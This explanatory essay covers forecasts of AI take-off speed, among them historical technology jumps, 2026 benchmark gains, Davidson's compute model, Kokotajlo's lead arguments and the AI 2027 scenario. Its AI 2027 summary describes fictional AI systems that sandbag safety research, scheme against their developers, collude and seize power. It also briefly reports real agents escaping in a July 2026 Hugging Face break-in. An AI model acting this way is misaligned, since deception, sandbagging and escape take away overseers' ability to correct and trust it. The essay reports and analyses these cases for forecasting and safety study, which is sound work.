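We can use history to estimate roughly how often technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, looked for such jumps in fields from ship size to superconductors. For each trend, its researchers estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years ahead of that rate each new record was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

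AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years, and called those of more than a hundred years large. Because some trends were short or erratic, the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. By the last major update in 2020, they had these counts:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of more than ten years | 20 |
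| Trends with at least one large, clear jump | 12 |
| All jumps of more than ten years | 88 |
| Events that caused those jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a large, clear jump | 10 |

The ten events include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. Large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. The only two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no such jumps, but the image recognition data covered just two years before the advance being studied.

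Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes were getting faster from 1903, but none could take the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected some sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed all at once. An AI system that does research could follow the same pattern if it kept improving but stayed of limited use until it could work without supervision.

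Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets improve before they could cross an ocean. Tracking the abilities that unsupervised research requires might give similar warning of overshoot. A jump may also be a sign that more rapid progress will follow. Of the 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, 14 did so at the same time as a jump.

Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve people expected. The SS *Great Eastern*, a ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships had been following a curve that rose towards infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not stay on that curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

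The same ambiguity limits what we can conclude from the study about a take-off. If AI progress accelerated smoothly, each release could bring a larger step than the last without any counting as a jump. The study covers sudden breaks from a trend, which it suggests are uncommon but far from unheard of, so it gives little reason to expect or rule out the growing steps in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

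### Two rapid rises in 2026

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose strikingly fast this year. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, the best of the leading systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

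There was at least one intermediate step, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in the official harness. Even without that step, AI Impacts' method couldn't classify the rise as a jump, because the benchmark began in March and had no earlier trend to break. The scores do show that a system can go from near-total failure to strong performance on a new kind of task within months. A company or regulator relying on this test for long-range warning would have got very little.

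Astra also scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Both results came out on the same day, so the extra 37 points came from ability the model already had, which better tools let it use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score as evidence that the model has saturated the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Chan and colleagues note that the model still fails some research debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Those tasks are much closer to the work that a take-off would require.

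The second rise was in hacking. OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In February 2026, the company treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, and about seven months later it declared Astra its first "Critical" one. The February label was a precaution, so the underlying ability may have taken more or less than seven months to rise from one level to the next.

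Benchmark scores give a more mixed picture of the last step. The programmer Simon Willison lists results for two hacking tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3%. Because Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, that test can't measure the full improvement, while the gain on ExploitGym is solid but unspectacular. A moderate improvement may have been enough to cross the line, much as a modest increase in range let aircraft compete with ships. Whether a model has crossed that line matters more to the people who have to prepare defences than how much it improved.

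Neither rise shows how much of the progress came from AI doing AI research. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and large bets on several kinds of training, an explanation that would also fit ordinary progress. A take-off would require gains to keep accelerating because AI was producing them, even without more people or chips. Chan and colleagues think automation had not raised research productivity enough for that by September 2026, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

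## A continuous take-off with a small lead

AI capability can grow faster than its developers planned for without a sudden jump. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who expects a continuous take-off, stated the idea in terms of world output, which statisticians already measure. He predicted that output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise the prediction could hardly be wrong, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it at least doubles, as long as the economy doesn't shrink in the other three.

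Christiano called this a slow take-off, but it is slow only compared with the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's scenario. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. If the one-year doubling followed immediately, output would quadruple in five years instead of the 50 it would take at today's rate. Christiano thought AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year would come years, not months or decades, before AI that could raise it to 100%.

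Smooth growth passes this test easily. Suppose world output, A, followed dA/dt = kA^p. With p = 2, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year one and then a one-year one. Even with p = 3, where each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, a four-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling. Only a sharper curve or a sudden jump would fail. Christiano's prediction is therefore about whether change will be sudden, and it could come true even if the world changes too fast for most institutions to follow.

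### The mediocre self-improver

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want something, someone will build a worse version of it first. So before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one would already be valuable, and companies would use it to speed up their research. The world would therefore have been changing quickly for some time before the great one arrived.

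He made a similar argument about money. If a project could raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build one that merely transformed the economy. The earlier project's investors would have made enormous profits in those six months.

Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a large gain in that ability could go unrealized until selection for something else happened to produce it. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

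Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a small change in a design can still have a huge effect. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, but it grows until something stops it if they produce 1,001. An AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might therefore come only days before one that is great at it.

The example shows that a threshold can exist, but the speed beyond it depends on the generation time. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001 in the next generation, the reaction takes about 693 generations to double. That is very quick in a nuclear pile, but if each generation took three months, as a large AI training run can, one doubling would take more than 170 years. Yudkowsky's take-off in "days" would require either a gain per generation well above the threshold or very short generations.

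Yudkowsky's objection to measuring a take-off by world output is stronger. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval still takes months. Growth could stay near its old trend until an AI was powerful enough to get round such obstacles, so a government waiting for output to double in four years might wait too long. But this is a problem with the measure, and weaker systems could still come before powerful ones, as they have so far. Nobody knows yet how long the stage of partly automated research will last.

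### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) tried to calculate the length of a continuous take-off. He defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI at the required scale. The measure therefore includes tasks that AI could automate, even if nobody has used it for them yet.

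Davidson's central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with half the computing power, the quality of software has doubled. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based this on several kinds of weak evidence. For example, GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, a factor of about 100,000 in total. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested a factor of only about 100.

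He then estimated how quickly the world would cover the distance:

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human investment alone | 8 |
| Full model with human investment alone | About 12 |
| Full model with AI automating research and the economy | About 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied assumptions | About 3 |

Automation shortens the wait because it lets people concentrate on the tasks AI can't yet do. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can put twice as much work into the rest, and output at least doubles. Davidson thought it could rise up to eightfold, because a huge amount of AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on others. If AI does a share x of the tasks, his best-guess formulas give a minimum gain of 1/(1−x) and a maximum of 1/(1−x)³. With 90% automation, the gain would be between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, but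 it would be at most 10-fold if the rest of the research had to wait for people.

The median was three years, but a tenth of the runs took less than about ten months to go from 20% to 100%, and another tenth took more than 12 years. After allowing for what the model left out, Davidson's own estimate was also three years, but with more weight on both extremes. He added some probability of a jump in capability and also expected delays in gathering data and putting new systems to work.

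All this comes before the take-off proper, since the period Davidson measures ends when AI matches human professionals at every cognitive task. He expected that AI would then probably take less than a year to far surpass human ability. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though neighbouring points differ only slightly in height.

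The blog also uses a calculation of Davidson's to show why the last stage might be so short. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose the next doubling is 100 times harder by the time AI can do the research, so it takes 4 million researcher-years. If the company devoted a tenth of the chips that trained such a system to research, they could run about 100 million copies of it. By simple division, the doubling would take about two weeks, and Davidson allowed about a month.

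But simple division assumes that the extra workers never slow one another down. A workforce of 100 million is 5,000 times as large as one of 20,000. If research speed rose only with the square root of the workforce, the larger workforce would be about 70 times as fast, and a doubling 100 times as hard would take nearly three years. *Astral Codex Ten* found that the acceleration in Davidson's model disappeared if the penalty for working in parallel was severe enough, or if a few tasks held up everything else. According to the blog, either setting had to be more extreme than ordinary economic experience suggests to have this effect, though that experience doesn't include a workforce of 100 million researchers.

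Some of the model's inputs are now out of date. Its median date for full automation was 2043, and it assumed investment would surge once the world "woke up" to AI, which Davidson expected in about 2034. In 2023, *Astral Codex Ten* called that date far too late, and AI spending has since risen enormously.

More recent models of the loop are mostly narrower. They assume AI that can do all of AI research and focus on whether better software alone would keep progress accelerating, rather than following chips, spending and automation across the whole economy. Davidson's own focus shifted the same way within months. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024), the transcript of a September 2023 talk, concentrates on software progress after full automation. The narrower models need fewer guesses, but they leave out the years of partial automation that Davidson's first model was built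 to describe.

### Kokotajlo's argument from conquest

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the view that smooth improvement in everyone's AI would keep rivals close behind and prevent any single project from dominating. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

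Kokotajlo drew his evidence from war. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had such a lead over the whole world of about 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and small, technologically advanced countries had often beaten large empires. He concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at several points in the industrial era. If progress became 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it became 100 times faster, about four months should be.

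This conversion assumes that everything a conqueror needs speeds up by the same factor. New ships had to be built before they could make old fleets obsolete. If AI made invention 100 times faster but shipyards only five times faster, a country four months ahead in invention might have very few of the new ships. The conversion is more reliable for weapons made mostly of software.

To explain how one project could stay ahead while the rest of the world made more discoveries, Kokotajlo imagined a set of projects that can each publish a discovery or hoard it. Everyone can use what is published, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. Having more ideas helps it make discoveries faster, which adds to its hoard.

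Kokotajlo doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because people and their institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Britain had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to seal off than one AI project. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since rich investors or a parent company could cover its losses for years, as DeepMind's parent had done.

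### The mistake about time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If the rival starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. The leader would need ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead.

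If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader's hoard of ideas would grow by enough to keep its lead in time constant. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He thought it more realistic that the leader would get perhaps 90% of its new ideas from public research, which would also speed up its rivals. Its lead in ideas would then still grow a little, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the take-off would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

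Many readers had disputed the claim that the lead would last, but as far as Kokotajlo could tell, none of them had spotted this mistake. One reader thought the correction only changed the numbers, but Kokotajlo thought it led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a take-off spread across many projects makes it harder for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

He kept two of his claims: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He also thought a decisive advantage would still be likely if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. He still guessed that such an advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaks would probably not keep pace with the technology.

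Christiano's position was closer to Kokotajlo's than Kokotajlo had expected. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a smaller body such as a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company wouldn't have to fight a government to control it.

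### What a fixed lag is worth

Kokotajlo's two cars stay the same time apart, but that doesn't settle how much more capable the leader is. If both sides follow the same accelerating curve, the answer comes from the growth equation. When p is above 1, its solution is:

A = [k(p−1)x]^(−1/(p−1))

Here x is the time left until the model reaches infinity. A follower with the same curve and a fixed lag has x + lag left. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's removes k:

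capability ratio = ((x + lag)/x)^(1/(p−1))

With Chan and colleagues' value of p, about 1.39, the exponent on the right is about 2.56. The ratios are:

| Time left to the model's infinity | Four-month lag | One-month lag | Half-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 62 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

A four-month lag thus leaves the leader about twice as capable as the follower a year before the infinity, and 62 times as capable a month before it. The ratio grows even though neither side makes a jump or does anything differently from the other. Under exponential growth (p = 1), the ratio would stay constant. For example, if capability doubled every four months, the leader would always be twice as capable as the follower.

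The value of a small lead depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that two or three laboratories are pulling ahead of the rest as an oligopoly and that AI tools are quickly changing research jobs, but argues that self-improvement will not lead to a fast take-off. If growth stays close to exponential, these laboratories could keep their lead for years without it becoming much more valuable.

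The ratio of 62 compares software quality in the model's units, so it doesn't mean 62 times the military or economic power. The last row also falls in the range where the model is least believable.

### Copying, theft and slow generations

The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Copying may shrink the follower's lag, but to keep the ratio at about 2.1, the lag would have to shrink in proportion to the time left, from four months to about 40 days and then to ten days. Copying would have to speed up as much as research does. Reading a published method might be fast enough, but hiring the people who know how to use it probably wouldn't be.

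Shared research weakens the result much more. Suppose the follower immediately receives nine-tenths of every gain the leader makes, measured in the units of A. As those gains accumulate, the starting gap becomes negligible by comparison, and the leader ends up at most about 11% ahead (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), however sharply the curve rises. This is the strongest form of Kokotajlo's wind. It stops helping the follower if the leader stops sharing its research, which he expected the top companies to do early in a take-off.

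Theft could suddenly narrow the gap late in the take-off. If a follower stole the leader's files a month and a half before the infinity and needed half a month to get them running, it would be half a month behind with a month to go, and the ratio would then be 2.8 instead of 62. If the lag stayed at half a month, the ratio would rise again to 5.9 with half a month left.

Other things could lengthen the lag. Kokotajlo lists lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, and the talent and investment that a known leader attracts. A small difference in resources would also add up. If two companies started level, 19 months from infinity, but one had fewer chips and progressed 10% more slowly at any given level of capability, it would get there about two months later.

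A minimum generation time sets a different limit. On the curve with p = 1.39, the doubling that begins a month before capability becomes infinite takes about a week. Davidson warned that training runs lasting several months might slow progress, and if every improvement needed such a run, progress could not follow the curve that far. If each generation takes at least four months, the same as the lag, the follower is one generation behind and the ratio is the gain from one generation. That would be 2 if each generation doubled capability and 10 if each multiplied it by ten. Long generations therefore keep the ratio small only if the gain from each one is also small.

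Some improvements don't need a new training run. Davidson counts better prompts, tools and software around the model as part of software progress, and a company can change these within days. A leader whose AI kept finding large gains this way could move much faster than you would expect from its training schedule, though such changes may be among the easiest for a rival to copy.

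## The AI 2027 scenario

The models described so far can estimate how long a take-off might last without estimating when it would start. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) dates the whole sequence. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task). In October 2027, the story splits into two endings, which reach superintelligence in December 2027 and April 2028. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside critique, called the scenario the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

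The authors wrote the story one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and started again many times. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that specific claims are useful to work through even if each is unlikely, though vague claims are more likely to be true. He says the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. At publication, 2027 was still the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, according to a note added to the website of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. One year can be the most likely even when most of the probability is spread over the years after it.

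### From coding assistant to superintelligence

The scenario tracks the feedback loop with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run, but it excludes gains from using more chips. AI 2027 estimates that those gains make up about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

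| Date | Leading system | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes any human at AI research | 50 |

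OpenBrain trains its models mainly for AI research and keeps the best ones for itself. In March 2027, it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments need chips and people still have to decide which experiments to run, a skill called "research taste". The company then uses its automated coders to build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks, including research taste. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully.

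Capability overshoots during these months. In April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. By September, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain, including its computer security, and researchers find signs that it is working against them. For example, it does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. By then, the company already depends on Agent-4. AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that a real company would never notice the problem.

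### The theft and the vote

In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepCent, China's leading developer, was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. By August 2027 it is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

Those numbers are consistent with the earlier calculation for a fixed lag. If OpenBrain's multiplier grew by a constant percentage each month from 4 in March to 25 in August, it would have been about 12 in June, close to DeepCent's figure two months later. The theft keeps China competitive but doesn't let it catch up, because DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and better security prevents a second theft. At a multiplier of 25, two months of work equals about four years of research on algorithms without AI help.

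In October, someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4 to the press, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain and decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The main argument for continuing is that a pause could let China take the lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

In the race ending, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gains influence by being an extraordinarily useful adviser to officials. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The large robot factories and new weapons come later, so the AI gains power through trust well before it could win by force. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty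 that replaces them both with a system serving neither country. In 2030, the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

**The slowdown ending.** The committee cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with a weaker system that reasons in readable English. Its multiplier is about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, but the president merges the chips of OpenBrain's American rivals into the project, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain gradually pulls ahead again.

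Even the slowdown ending is a fast take-off. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending. Humans keep control of it, but only through a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in a bargain with the American AI, and a bloodless coup in China follows in 2030. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending, in which the technical safety problem is solved but a very small group holds enormous power.

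### Where the multipliers come from

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They assume that the coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power for training stays fixed. For each step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed up the work. A simulation then increases this speedup gradually between milestones.

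| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

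The median estimates of human-only time add up to 118 years, which the forecast compresses into about one year. But the last range is so wide that, even if the superhuman coder arrived on schedule, the forecast leaves at least a 10% chance that software progress alone would not produce superintelligence this century.

The multiplier of 5 comes from guesses about what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour:

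- It could give all its chips to the most urgent project for a time (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less computing power on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

Kokotajlo and Lifland subtract a little because copies of one system may share blind spots. The result is 5.8, which they round down to 5, though the scenario uses 4.

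Kokotajlo and Lifland applied a similar method to the superhuman researcher and got a 417-fold speedup in research, which they rejected because it felt too high. They preferred to start with researchers who work 30 times faster but have no extra chips. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would leave research at 60% of its present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, then extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut and got 22%. (Their formula actually gives about 26%, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty in their guesses.) Multiplying 30 by 22% gives about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having more workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved it for the lack of diversity, which gave a 26-fold speedup.

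A second survey led to almost the same estimate. Five current or former employees of frontier companies were asked by what factor 30 fast copies of every colleague would speed up AI progress, and their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to cover only software progress and multiplied it by the same factor of 2.5, which gave roughly 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations use the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends in the industry.

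The 19 years are also based on estimates. If it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best, total research grows by half between those two points, from 10 years to 15. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If going from the median to the best took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19.

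Almost every stage therefore relies on judgement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that there isn't enough evidence to avoid this. They also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected the step to the superintelligent researcher to take a year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about four months.

### Criticisms and corrections

A common objection is that a few slow tasks would cap the speed-up, as in the earlier example of a tenfold limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each one produces more progress. This answers the arithmetic well, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on research taste. Their main evidence on taste is the same survey of eight people. The median guess was that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose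 researchers all had median taste, but no survey can cover taste beyond that of the best human.

AI 2027 also assumes unusually high returns to research effort. In its simplified model, each doubling of total research doubles the value of an AI researcher's work about four times, so r = 4. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time AI 2027 was written. If r were 1.2, the same method would put the step estimated at 19 years of human work at about 200 years, and the simulated time would rise from about four months to about three years.

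They reply that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Better algorithms can also do things that the old ones couldn't do with any amount of compute, much as no amount of study would let Magnus Carlsen play chess as well as the best programs. This is plausible, but such gains are hard to measure. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that r is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for experiments and data.

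The date of the superhuman coder comes from a separate model, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which allows for faster-than-exponential growth in AI's coding ability. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first, and it is hard to distinguish that curve from an ordinary exponential with only a few years of data. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, which made his own timelines somewhat longer, and added an analysis of how much the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth mattered. The blogger titotal also criticised the modelling, and one reader of that critique pointed to a similar parameter in the model's replacement.

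That replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. A large part of the change comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. This undermines the scenario's early steps, in which multipliers of 1.5 and 3 help bring the superhuman coder forward to March 2027, but it has less bearing on how fast AI would progress afterwards.

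### How the scenario compares with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025, including one that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If progress kept to that pace from the scenario's publication in April 2025 onward, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around May 2029.

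That extrapolation is a weak guide to the take-off. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, but the events it describes for 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. Progress that ran at 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 could fall much further behind if the multipliers were too high, or catch up if they were too low.

The multiplier was also the scenario's worst prediction, with a score of 17%. One of the graders commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because of a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. AI 2027 was written before METR published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project now accepts that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. It now estimates that AI gave about as much help in late 2025 as it had originally thought AI was giving early that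 year. The evidence is still poor. One reader noted that users of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%.

The grader said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, by a growing margin. Some predictions can't be graded yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong gave the example of the claim that a model is aligned, which nobody can check until something goes badly wrong.

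The scenario got the general direction of early 2026 right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who is not a neutral judge, credits it with predicting that AI agents would rapidly take over coding. The scenario also predicted that the AI of early 2026 would be bad at video games it hadn't played before. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores in March supported this prediction, but the weakness was shrinking quickly, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

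The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the scenario less well. Agent-4 stays in its data centre because escaping could expose it and it expects to gain more by seeming trustworthy. OpenAI's real agents were far less capable and escaped anyway. Weaker systems may give more visible warnings than the scenario allows for, though that would be little comfort if later systems hid the same behaviour better.

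### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a successor, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is part of the story and shouldn't be read as a median forecast.

The podcast 80,000 Hours summarises the plan in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions, with checks on each side's compliance, and use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread control of the technology more widely. The economy would still double about once a year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs.

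In Plan A, the governments make their agreement earlier than in the slowdown ending, while people can still negotiate it and check it for themselves. In that ending, the treaty comes after both countries have built superhuman systems, and the AIs write its real terms in secret.

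## The software intelligence explosion as a model

The forecast behind *AI 2027* relied on judgement at almost every stage. Other researchers have tried to get more out of the historical record. They estimate how much work past improvements in AI software took, then ask what would happen if AI did all of that work on a fixed stock of chips. Most of their models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

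dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a constant research staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the same staff adds a constant amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

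Full automation ties E to A. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, doubling A also doubles E. Putting A in place of E gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, that is, when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of its work. When r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last.

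Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is the research organisation where Davidson works.) One automated researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling takes:

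| Outcome | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

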